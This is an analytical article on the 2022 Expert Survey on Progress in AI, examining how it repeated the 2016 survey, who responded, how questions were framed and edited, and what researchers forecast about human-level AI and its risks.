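# The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI: how it repeated the 2016 survey and what it found

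## What the 2022 survey was and why the 2016 questions were asked again

The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a survey of machine learning researchers about when artificial intelligence will match human abilities and what will follow if it does. AI Impacts, a small research project in Berkeley, California, ran it from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and received 738 responses, some partial. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the survey was a rerun of one from 2016, with almost all of the questions identical.

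The combined answers implied a 50 percent chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by about 2059. Answers to a similar question about every occupation implied a date roughly a century later. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 69 percent of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

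The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, so half of the respondents gave that figure or lower and half gave that figure or higher. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and a minority of very high answers can pull it far above the median, as happened with the extremely bad outcome, where the mean was 14 percent.

The survey closed about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which affects how to interpret its results. The respondents knew large language models from their work, but few people outside the field did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on this survey and the one that followed in October 2023. By then, ChatGPT, two widely signed letters on AI safety and the first moves toward regulation had changed how people discussed AI. The first three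 runs of the survey, called waves, took place in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the 2022 wave is the last one from before the public took much notice of AI.

Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the survey, and Weinstein-Raun analysed the data with Zach Stein-Perlman and John Salvatier. Grace had founded AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano. The project is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI. AI Impacts says it began as an experiment in ranking charitable causes through structured argument and only later turned to AI risk. The organisers therefore had a declared interest in the subject. Grace and Salvatier had also helped to write the 2016 study, which made the repeat more likely to be faithful to the original but less independent. AI Impacts did, however, release the anonymised answers for anyone to analyse.

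*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the original survey, conducted in May and June 2016. The team contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. The team had developed the questions through interviews with researchers, and they ranged from single tasks such as folding laundry to the automation of all work and its effects on humanity. The pooled answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, and an even chance that they would be able to take over every job within 122 years. Katja Grace's website describes the paper as one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017. People keep quoting such well-known forecasts long after the respondents may have changed their minds, so there was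 a fair reason to ask the questions again.

### What a repeat can show

With a single survey, researchers cannot tell whether the answers reflect settled opinion or just who happened to respond. Repeating the survey can show whether opinion has changed and whether patterns in the answers are stable.

In the 2016 wave, forecasts depended on how the question was framed. Some respondents estimated the probability of an event by given future dates (the fixed-years question). Others estimated the number of years until the event reached given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities question). The two should produce the same forecast, but the fixed-years question produced later dates. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports the same difference in the new data. In all three waves, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia also expected human-level machines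 sooner than those who had taken it in North America. Patterns that recur in a new sample after six years are unlikely to be flukes, but they don't show that the forecasts are right.

How much a repeated survey can show about how answers have changed depends on what the researchers keep the same. They can ask a new sample the same questions, ask the same people the same questions, or reword the questions.

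Putting the same questions to a new sample, drawn in the same way, measures change in a field. It cannot show that any individual changed their mind, because the people in the field also change. Machine learning is an extreme case because it grew so much between the surveys. The full author lists of both conferences yielded 1,634 contacts in 2016, whereas a random half of the authors yielded about 4,271 in 2022. Even if every researcher from 2016 had kept the same view, the newcomers could still have moved the forecast.

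A matched panel, which puts the same questions to the same people, removes that doubt. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used one in 2019. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier answers. Within this group, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2062 to 2076. With only 49 people, the team could not rule out that this 14-year shift was due to chance.

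Some groups also drop out of a panel more than others. Of the people who replied the second time, 14 percent had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29 percent of those who did not reply, and the Asian-educated group had given by far the earliest forecasts in 2016. This difference may matter less than it seems, because no single trait predicted a reply once the team considered all the traits together. A panel also leaves out everyone who has joined the field since the first survey.

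Survey results are hardest to compare when the questions have been reworded. In the same 2019 project, Zhang and colleagues asked a new, larger sample about human-level machine intelligence, this time defined as machines that can collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Under the 2016 definition, machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The new sample gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. When the team recalculated the 2016 answers with the same statistical method, the date was 2058. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that opinion was stable.

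That reading may be wrong. All else being equal, people should expect an easier target to be reached sooner. If the date stayed the same while the target became easier, opinion may have shifted later and the new wording may have hidden the shift. The panel, which got the old wording, did shift later, though 49 people are too few to settle the matter. Or perhaps respondents pay little attention to the details of a definition and answer a vaguer question about "human-level AI". The 2019 data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. AI Impacts says that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own because the wording changed, and adds that small changes in phrasing had already shifted answers considerably. Rewording can still be worthwhile when a question is bad, but the new answers can't then be directly compared with those from earlier years.

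The 2022 survey mostly follows the new-sample design, but it is a partial replication. Grace described it as "as similar to the 2016 one as practical". She added two questions about human extinction because the old answer category "extremely bad" seemed ambiguous to her in retrospect. AI Impacts also made a few changes to existing questions. It promised a list of them in August 2022, but the page still described the list as forthcoming after its last revision in May 2023, so anyone who needs exact comparability has to compare the two questionnaires. AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and gave them the questions they had received before. The results page describes this matched panel but gives no separate results for it.

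The word "replication" can also mislead because the survey measured opinions, which can change between surveys. When a laboratory repeats an experiment and gets a different number, the first result comes under suspicion, but a different forecast date in 2022 does not refute the one from 2016.

### The two definitions of human-level AI

The survey asked in two main ways when machines will be able to do everything that people do for work. The two versions sound alike, and people who quote the survey often fail to distinguish them.

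The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The questionnaire that AI Impacts published also includes instructions to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Surgery would count as something machines can do even if patients refused to let a machine operate on them or a legislature banned it. But cost is part of the definition, so a machine that operates better than a surgeon at ten times the price would not qualify.

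An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor, or FAOL, arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, that is, when for any occupation such machines "could be built". The same two instructions apply, but respondents answered more questions before reaching this one. They first gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable and gave a forecast for that.

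Only the questions on the timing of HLMI included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The questionnaire does not define such a disruption, but a world war or a severe pandemic would presumably count. The HLMI date is therefore a forecast that assumes science continues without major disruption, and quoting it without that condition changes the claim. The FAOL questions had no such instruction, so respondents could factor the risk of a catastrophe into their answers.

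The missing condition may explain part of why the FAOL dates are so much later than the HLMI dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues mention it, along with the series of questions about single occupations, but say they do not know what accounts for the gap, which exceeded sixty years in every wave. On the face of it, the gap should be small, since an occupation is made up of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Read literally, FAOL might even be easier to reach, because it requires only that the machines could be built, whereas the HLMI question asks about HLMI "existing".

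HLMI is also stricter than many of the terms people use in its place. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues adapted it from an earlier expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They changed "most" to "every" and "as well as" to "better", and added the condition about cost. Surveys with looser definitions should, all else equal, produce earlier dates. People still substitute one term for another. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, presents an HLMI date from the 2023 wave among its findings on "AGI timelines". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, and few of the definitions in use require machines to be better and cheaper at everything.

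### Funding and publication

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was supposed to pay for the survey. Its staff had encouraged the project, but FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the grant never came. In AI Impacts' year-end newsletter, Stewart and Grace (2022) wrote that paying the participants cost around $30,000 and invited someone else to cover it. AI Impacts' other recent funders were Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The 2025 paper lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funders of the research.

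AI Impacts put the first results online on a page dated 3 August 2022, the last day it accepted responses. Grace's blog post followed a day later and warned that the report was preliminary. By its last update, on 26 May 2023, the page had gained an account of how the team cleaned the data, results for single occupations, the full spread of answers on good and bad outcomes, and a list of places that had cited the survey. Nearly all of those places were in the press, and half were in the New York Times. Much of the survey's public reputation therefore rests on a web page that had not been peer reviewed. The peer-reviewed account, which covers the 2022 and 2023 waves together, appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

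These versions differ slightly. The suggested citation originally listed Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace, but the revised page lists Grace first and adds Salvatier. Both citations refer to the same survey, and the 2026 review still uses the older order. The date for an even chance of HLMI is 2059 on the web page and 2060 in the journal. The web page gives no overall date for FAOL because AI Impacts had not yet analysed those answers in May 2023; the 2164 figure comes from the joint paper.

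## Reaching the researchers: who was invited and who answered

For the 2022 survey, an expert was anyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. AI Impacts randomly divided all the authors at those conferences between its own survey and one run by another group. It then searched for email addresses in the conference papers, in other public data and in the records of the 2016 and 2019 surveys. It contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, a response rate of 17 percent.

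| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors drawn from | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | Five conferences and a journal, 2022 |
| Share of authors used | All | Random half | All |
| People contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Reward | Money, amount not given | $50 in the final round | $50 |

This definition of an expert is broad enough to include both a student who ran some of the experiments for a paper and the professor who heads the lab. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years in 2016 and five in 2023, so most respondents know current research well but have not followed the field for long.

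The random division halved the sample, which made the survey somewhat less precise but should not have biased the answers. The effect of the address search is harder to judge, because AI Impacts does not report the share of names for which it found addresses in 2022. In 2023 the team found addresses for 92 percent. Using records from older surveys would have made it slightly easier to find people who had already been publishing in 2015 or 2018.

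Small differences between the response rates mean little, partly because the surveys may have counted invitations differently. In 2023, 8 percent of the emails bounced or failed, and the team excluded those addresses when calculating the 15 percent response rate. AI Impacts does not say whether the 2022 count of 4,271 includes dead addresses. If 8 percent of them were dead, the 2022 response rate among people who could have read the invitation was nearly 19 percent.

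A 17 percent response rate is ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent and surveys that invited more people tended to have lower rates. In the preprint of their paper, they also mention a survey of life scientists with a 15.7 percent response rate. The 17 percent is for the survey as a whole, but AI Impacts put one of the new extinction questions to only a random part of the sample, so the 162 people who answered it make up about 4 percent of those invited.

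Researchers who published only at venues other than NeurIPS and ICML could not be invited. In the 2016 study, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that authors at these two conferences might not represent AI as a whole. They compared their result with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who had asked other groups an almost identical question about HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine learning researchers in the 2016 study. The 2023 wave added four more venues, and people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave nearly the same HLMI date as those who had not. The choice of conferences seems to matter little, at least for estimates of timing.

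### What recipients knew, and what they were paid

People with strong views about AI risk may be more or less likely than others to accept an invitation to a survey about it. The organisers therefore kept the subject vague. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the 2022 invitation described the topic in very broad terms and did not mention AI risk.

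The invitation did link to the Google Scholar page for the 2016 paper. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace points out that this page contains nothing about extinction. A recipient who opened the paper itself would have found a result about "extremely bad" outcomes, but probably few did so before deciding whether to take part.

Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations, using different combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (a research centre at Oxford that studied risks to human survival), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, or none at all. Every combination of logos drew a response rate between 8 and 9 percent. Some affiliations did better than others, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, while Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly.

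Grace says this was not a careful experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and favoured the versions that looked promising. Even a larger trial could not have shown from response rates alone whether the choice of logo affected who answered. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's name attracted some worried researchers and put off as many sceptical ones, the response rate would stay the same while the answers shifted. To detect that, she would have had to compare the answers, and she reports only the rates.

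Reminders made a much larger difference. They raised the response rate from 8 or 9 percent to about 17 percent, so roughly half of the respondents answered only after at least one reminder. This made it easy to compare early answers with late ones, but neither the results page nor the journal paper does so. People who need several reminders may resemble those who never reply more than prompt respondents do, so finding similar early and late answers would have given some reassurance that the people who never replied held similar views.

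The team usually offered money as well, and after some experimentation it settled on $50 for the final round. A survey like this needs responses from people with no particular interest in the subject, and payment gives them a reason to take part. AI Impacts does not report how well each offer worked in 2022, but the team ran a better test the following year. It offered $50 to a pilot group of 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then offered the money to everyone.

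### People who had answered before

Some respondents had taken the survey before, and AI Impacts wanted their answers for the matched panel. It gave them a slightly longer questionnaire with their old questions and some others from 2019, while newcomers got a random selection of questions. The panel's results appear to be unpublished. They are not on the results page, and Grace and colleagues do not mention the panel in the journal paper.

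It is also unclear how many of the 738 respondents belonged to the panel. AI Impacts writes that former participants got their old questions so that they could "also" be included in the panel, which suggests that some of them counted in the main sample too. It does not say whether the 738 include former participants who had published nothing at the 2021 conferences. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2019 survey had 524. If all of them were invited and about 24 percent replied, as the 2016 group did in 2019, they would number about 200, more than a quarter of the sample. The true number is probably far smaller, since only those who had published again in 2021 and landed in the right random half clearly belonged in the main sample.

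The number of returning participants matters for the comparison with 2016 because they may remember roughly what they said and repeat it, which would make opinion look more stable than it was. They have also shown they are willing to answer surveys about the future of AI, and have been in the field longer than most newer researchers. Giving them the same questions as before is less of a problem, because the earlier surveys had mostly assigned those questions at random. Anyone repeating the survey should report the main results with and without returning participants.

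### What is known about the respondents

The journal paper's long appendices on who took part are almost entirely about the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues do not break down the 2022 respondents by region, workplace or how much they had thought about the subject. The best available substitute is to look at the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

In 2016 the team compared respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not replied. The two groups came from similar regions, but women made up 5 percent of the respondents and 10 percent of the non-respondents. Respondents also had, on average, about 40 percent fewer citations and 2.5 fewer years in the field. Grace and colleagues called these differences small, which understates the gap in citations, but neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

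The 2023 comparison showed larger gaps. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84 percent. According to the paper's abstract, most groups responded at similar rates, but that hardly describes people in industry. Companies train many of the most capable models, so a survey that underrepresents their staff may miss people with relevant knowledge.

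A gap in participation biases the results only if the missing group would have answered differently. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both industry and academia. Women tended to expect less extreme results, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers. Region matters more. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for Europeans and North Americans. Since people in Asia were also less likely to respond, AI Impacts argues that a perfectly representative sample would have given earlier dates and higher risks. If the same pattern held in 2022, the regional gap made the dates later and the risks lower, which is the opposite of the bias critics usually suspect.

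Few respondents seem to have been enthusiasts. In 2016, 8 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and in 2023, 7.6 percent did. The 2022 figure was probably similar.

Two tables in the journal paper's appendix seem to conflict on whether people who had thought more about the subject gave different answers. In one, 71 percent of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought "a little" or "very little". In the other, the median is 5 percent both for people who had thought more and for those who had thought less. A group's median can't be 5 percent if 71 percent of its members answered above 10, so either the tables divide people differently or one of them is wrong.

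The 71 percent looks like the mistake. Together with the 34 percent, it implies about 1,000 people above 10 percent, but the whole 2023 sample had only about 1,030 people at 10 percent or higher. That would leave almost nobody from the large group who had given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought. It is better not to quote the table until someone checks this against the data. The difference was much smaller on the direct extinction questions, where the median was 9 percent among people who had thought more and 5 percent among those who had thought less.

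### People who left partway through

Of the 738 people who responded to the 2022 survey, 536 (73 percent) finished it. In 2023, 95 percent of those who began the survey reached the end, and Grace argues in the *FAQ* that hardly anyone can therefore have left in protest at questions about risk. That argument does not apply to the 2022 survey because its completion rate was much lower.

Part of the difference may come from how the team counted. In 2023 it left out 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. Including them lowers the share who finished from 95 to 81 percent. The 2022 total may include some such people, since only 711 of the 738 answered any forecasting questions. Changes in payment may also have contributed, since someone who expects $50 has a good reason to finish the survey.

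The outcome question asks respondents to divide 100 percent among five long-run results of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Only 559 of the 738 respondents answered it in 2022, so 179 answers are missing. Grace and colleagues write that all participants received this question, and they list no excluded answers for it, so neither random assignment nor data cleaning explains the gap.

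Nearly all of this gap is probably due to people dropping out of the survey. In 2023, respondents could not continue without answering the outcome question. If that was also true in 2022, all 536 people who finished had answered it, another 23 answered it and left later, and the other 179 left before answering. Even if people could skip the question, drop-out would still account for most of the gap. Grace and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the people who saw any given question answered it. If this held for the outcome question in 2022, at most 621 people saw it, and at least 117 had already left.

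These counts don't show why people left, so they don't separate someone who quit on reading the words "human extinction" from someone who got bored a page earlier. Still, if only about 23 people left after answering the outcome question, the later questions about risk did not drive many away.

Two extreme cases show how far the drop-out could have distorted the results. If all 179 missing people would have given lower probabilities of an extremely bad outcome than everyone who answered, the true median would be the answer about a third of the way up the recorded ones. A quarter of respondents answered 0 and the recorded median was 5 percent, so the true median would be above 0 and no higher than 5 percent. The share giving at least a 10 percent chance would fall from 48 to about 36 percent. If all the missing people would instead have given at least a 10 percent chance, that share would rise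 to about 61 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is much wider than in 2023, when only 3 percent of the answers were missing.

The mean probability given to the extremely bad outcome was 14 percent in 2022, compared with 9 percent in both 2016 and 2023. The unusual drop-out alone cannot explain this difference, because the mean would still have been between 10 and 11 percent if every missing person had answered 0.

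### People who never answered

About 3,500 of the people invited in 2022 did not respond at all. With that many people missing, their answers could have moved the median almost anywhere, so calculating the worst case is useless here. Any argument that nonresponse did not seriously bias the results has to rest on indirect evidence.

Grace's best argument is based on the 2023 respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. People who have hardly considered a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they are worried about it. So, she argues, worried volunteers cannot be the reason the median is at least 5 percent.

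This argument about the median is good but weaker than it may seem. Respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 0, 5 and 10, so a median can stay at 5 percent while many individual answers change. The mean and the share of people above 10 percent would be more sensitive tests, but Grace does not give them for this group on the extinction questions. The argument also covers only worried people who take part. Researchers who find the whole subject silly may have thought little about it and may decline the survey for that reason, so they would be missing from the low-thought group too.

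There is little evidence about why researchers declined to take part. In 2024 the invitation included a link where people could give their reasons for declining. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of recipients did so. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Researchers with these objections would probably have given low probabilities of extinction, so their absence would raise the survey's estimates, but two replies are too few to show how common such refusals are.

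Much of the 2023 evidence should apply reasonably well to 2022, because the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held much the same opinions as the rest, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in all three waves. Selection is therefore unlikely to have produced that median. The 2022 mean and the finding that 48 percent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance deserve less confidence, because they depend more on who answered and because so many people left the survey early.

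Grace suggests improving on this by paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. A team repeating the survey could offer the larger payment to a random sample of people who had ignored every reminder, then compare their answers with those of the other respondents.

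## Deciding which questions to keep, alter and add

AI Impacts changed the 2016 questionnaire very little. It kept every group of questions that Grace and colleagues list in their paper on the 2016 survey, and added only one, a pair of questions about extinction. The printed questionnaire fills 42 pages, but the survey software showed each person only a small part of it, so AI Impacts told respondents to expect it to take about 15 minutes.

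The table lists the groups, or blocks, in their printed order. "Kept" means that the 2016 survey had the block and AI Impacts has reported no change to it. The page labels come from the questionnaire. Each person most likely got only one of the blocks that share a label.

| Page label | Block | What it asked | Compared with 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | HLMI timing | When HLMI will exist | Kept |
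| 1 of 7 | Automation of occupations | When machines could do four named occupations, one that the respondent chose, and all of them | Kept |
| 2 of 7 | Intelligence explosion | How fast technology and AI would improve after HLMI | Kept |
| 3 of 7 | Outcome question | How good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run | Kept |
| 4 of 7 | Causes of progress | How much less progress there would have been with less of five inputs | Kept |
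| 4 of 7 | Progress in one's own area | How far the respondent's area has come towards human level | Kept |
| 4 of 7 | Views of colleagues | Whether the respondent disagrees with other researchers, and whether worries about AI rest on misunderstandings | Kept |
| 5 of 7 | 32 tasks | When each task will be feasible for AI | Edited in at least two tasks |
| 6 of 7 | Stuart Russell's argument | Whether a stated argument for AI risk points at an important problem | Kept, though one answer option may differ |
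| 6 of 7 | Priority of safety research | Whether society should prioritize it more or less | Kept |
| None | Extinction | The general extinction question and the loss-of-control question | New |
| 7 of 7 | Demographics | Prior thought about the subject, workplace, research area, region of first degree | Kept |

The questions on an intelligence explosion concern the idea that machines able to do research would speed up all research, including research on AI. Respondents assumed that HLMI exists and estimated how likely technological progress was to accelerate dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty. The medians were 20 and 80 percent, as in 2016. A second question covered machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", for which the medians were 10 and 60 percent. Its wording also includes machines that are only vastly cheaper than humans, so these answers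 are not purely forecasts of superhuman ability. The last question set out the argument for a runaway feedback loop, and the median respondent gave it an "about even chance" of being broadly correct.

The questions about the causes of progress ask respondents to imagine that the past decade had only half as much of some input and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. AI Impacts reports medians of 25 percent less for researchers, 35 percent for funding, and 50 percent each for training datasets and algorithms. Hardware got the highest figure, 60 percent, but its question imagines a larger cut, so the answers cannot show that hardware mattered more than data or algorithms. It supposes that computing had become 5 times cheaper over some period when it had really become 20 times cheaper, which leaves it at four times its actual price. The team kept the hardware question's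 awkward wording to match the earlier survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also noticed far more answers of 0 and 100 percent in this block of questions than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood it.

In the block on views of colleagues, 59 percent of the 2022 respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Nearly every block ends with two optional text boxes, one for comments on how the respondent understood the questions and one for the considerations behind the answers. These boxes are worth keeping in any repeat of the survey because they can help the organisers notice misreadings that could not be detected from the numbers alone.

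### One path through the survey

The software first randomly assigns Ana, an invented respondent, to the fixed-probabilities framing, which she keeps for every question about timing. It then sends her to the direct question on HLMI, so she never sees the questions about truck drivers and surgeons. She gets one of the questions on an intelligence explosion and then the outcome question, which went to everyone.

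Ana gets one of the three blocks labelled "4 of 7", the one on her own area. She has worked on speech recognition for four years and thinks it has come 40 percent of the way from where it was when she started to roughly human level. She then makes forecasts for a handful of the 32 tasks. She says how much society should prioritize safety research, but never reads Russell's argument. Finally, she answers one of the extinction questions, followed by questions about her background.

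Ana's path follows the page labels and the rules AI Impacts described for 2023, because the export of the 2022 questionnaire does not show how respondents were routed through it. One uncertain detail is the number of tasks per person, which was four in 2023. In 2022, 711 people gave 5,218 answers about timing, which fits four or five tasks each after subtracting the questions on HLMI and occupations.

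Random assignment explains most of the small counts in the results. The 2022 analysis uses 461 answers on HLMI and 202 on full automation of labor, a split of about 70 to 30. It has 263 answers on the priority of safety research, roughly half the number of people who finished, as expected if the software chose at random between that question and Russell's argument. The loss-of-control question has only 162 answers because most of the 738 respondents never saw it. Over 90 percent of those who saw any given question answered it, so at most 180 people can have seen this one.

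The general extinction question has another 149 answers, for a total of 311 across the two questions. Since 536 people finished the survey, many of them must have received neither. AI Impacts says the two questions went to a subset of respondents but does not explain how it chose its size. In 2023 the team gave one of three versions to everyone who reached that point in the survey.

Splitting the sample lets a 15-minute survey cover far more questions. Researchers can also measure the effect of a question's wording by giving different versions to similar groups and comparing their answers. But fewer people answer each question, so the results are less precise. With 162 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the 559 answers to the outcome question. Because of the split, no newcomer to the survey answered both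 the HLMI question and the one on full automation of labor, so we cannot tell from the data whether any one person would put the two events decades apart.

Ana's answers about her own area also yield a rough forecast. At a steady pace, 40 percent in four years means ten years for the whole distance, with six remaining. The formula in Grace and colleagues' journal paper gives the ten. If they did not then subtract the years respondents had already worked, their reported 2023 median of 19 years is too long. A team that repeats this block should do the subtraction explicitly. The block also includes a question about whether progress was faster in the first or second half of the respondent's time in the area. In 2022, 56 percent chose the second half and 18 percent the first, so a forecast that assumes a steady pace may be too long even after the subtraction.

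### Two ways of asking when

In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. One respondent might write 10, 30 and 80 years. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the percentage probability that HLMI exists in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI and the same instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

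Both framings ask for points on the same curve, which gives the probability that HLMI will exist by each future date. If Ana is consistent, she should answer the fixed-years version with 10 percent for 10 years, between 10 and 50 percent for 20 years, and a little over 50 percent for 40 years. Real respondents' answers to the fixed-years version, taken as a group, imply later dates.

Grace and colleagues already knew in 2016 that the two framings gave different answers, because the difference had appeared in their pilot studies and then in every forecasting question of the survey. Earlier surveys about human-level AI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting had used fixed years. The team found no clear guidance on which is more accurate, so they used both and averaged the results. By 2022 there was another reason to keep both. The 2016 date was an average over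 the two framings, so dropping either would have moved the new date even if no researcher had changed their mind. The drawback is that the headline date lies between two sets of answers that disagree.

In the fixed-years version, the questions on tasks and occupations use 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question uses 40 instead of 50. Grace and colleagues explain that this discrepancy began as a mistake in an earlier survey and that they kept it for consistency. The paper on the 2016 survey gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, but Zhang and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, report that the 2016 HLMI question used 10, 20 and 40. For anyone rebuilding the survey, the questionnaire is a safer source for the years than the paper.

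### Finding the edits

AI Impacts never published its promised list of changed questions. It mentions "several minor edits to task descriptions for ongoing accuracy" in its methods FAQ, and a comparison of the 2016 and 2022 texts shows two edits that fit this description, both to background notes.

One task is to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games. In the 2016 note, some of these games "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, a kind of game-playing program from 2015. In 2022 the wording became "initially posed problems". The other task is to learn to sort very long lists of numbers. In the 2016 note, Neural Turing Machines, an early attempt to give neural networks a memory they could write to, "have not been able to do this". The 2022 wording was "the original Neural Turing Machines could not do this". The edits stopped the notes from presenting old limits as current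 ones but did not change the tasks, so they probably had little effect on the forecasts.

However, some notes were not updated. The task of recognizing an object after seeing a single picture of it still came with the remark that "Currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples", with a source from 2015. The note on assembling LEGO still cited a 2016 result in which a robot joined single large pieces. Respondents who thought these notes described AI in 2022 might have given later dates than they otherwise would have.

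A third difference is in the question that asks respondents, after they read Russell's argument, whether it points at an important problem. The fourth of its five answers is "Yes, an important problem" in the table that Grace and colleagues printed for 2016, but "Yes, a very important problem" in the 2022 questionnaire. The table may have shortened the answer, and the wording may be the same in both years. If the wording changed, the shares who chose that answer in the two years are not directly comparable.

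Such cases can be settled by checking the 2016 questionnaire, which is available as a PDF and as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. The printout is easy to search, but the organisers warn that importing it probably introduced typographic errors and that it lacks parts of the randomization logic, so the PDF is safer for a word-by-word comparison. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the survey used one definition of HLMI throughout, so a repeat needs to match only that one.

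Some questions changed meaning even though their wording stayed the same. "Over the past decade" covered roughly 2006 to 2016 in the first survey and 2012 to 2022 in the second, so the answers on the causes of progress cover different periods. The question on safety research asks how much society should prioritize it relative to how much it "is currently prioritized". If society gave it more priority in 2022 than in 2016, someone who answered "more" both times was asking for a higher level the second time. Rewording the questions would not fix this, because they are meant to be about the present.

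### Keeping tasks that machines may already do

AI Impacts kept all 32 tasks from 2016, whether or not it thought machines could already do them, including some that had become less useful for forecasting. A task counts as feasible if at least one of the richest labs could get a machine to do it in less than a year. The questionnaire has no option for "already feasible", so respondents who think a task already is have to answer 0 years or 100 percent. The combined date mixes these answers with forecasts from people who think the task is not yet feasible, and does not show how many people were in each group.

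Keeping an old task also leaves fewer answers for the others. With 32 tasks and four or five per person, each task got about 100 answers at most, divided between the two framings. Dropping eight tasks would have given each of the others a third more answers. The list also reflects what researchers were working on in 2016. Eight of the 32 tasks involve playing games or explaining moves in them, and none involves carrying out a whole software project.

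Keeping the old tasks preserves the comparison with 2016, and it means the organisers do not have to decide which tasks machines have already achieved. Researchers disagree about that, and if the organisers removed tasks, the list would depend on their own view of how fast AI is moving. In 2023 the team again kept all 32 tasks and added seven, such as building a payment-processing website and installing the wiring in a house. A later team could also give a random half of respondents an "already feasible" box, which would separate those answers from forecasts while leaving the question unchanged for the other half.

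### The 2019 survey, which changed the wording

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues made the opposite choice and reworded many questions for their new sample, including the central definition.

| | High-level machine intelligence, 2016 and 2022 | Human-level machine intelligence, new sample in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Machines can between them do nearly all economically relevant work "better than the median human paid to do that task" |
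| Share of tasks | All | More than 90 percent |
| Cost | Machines must be cheaper | Not part of the definition |
| Dates in the fixed-years version | 10, 20 and 40 years | 10, 20 and 50 years |

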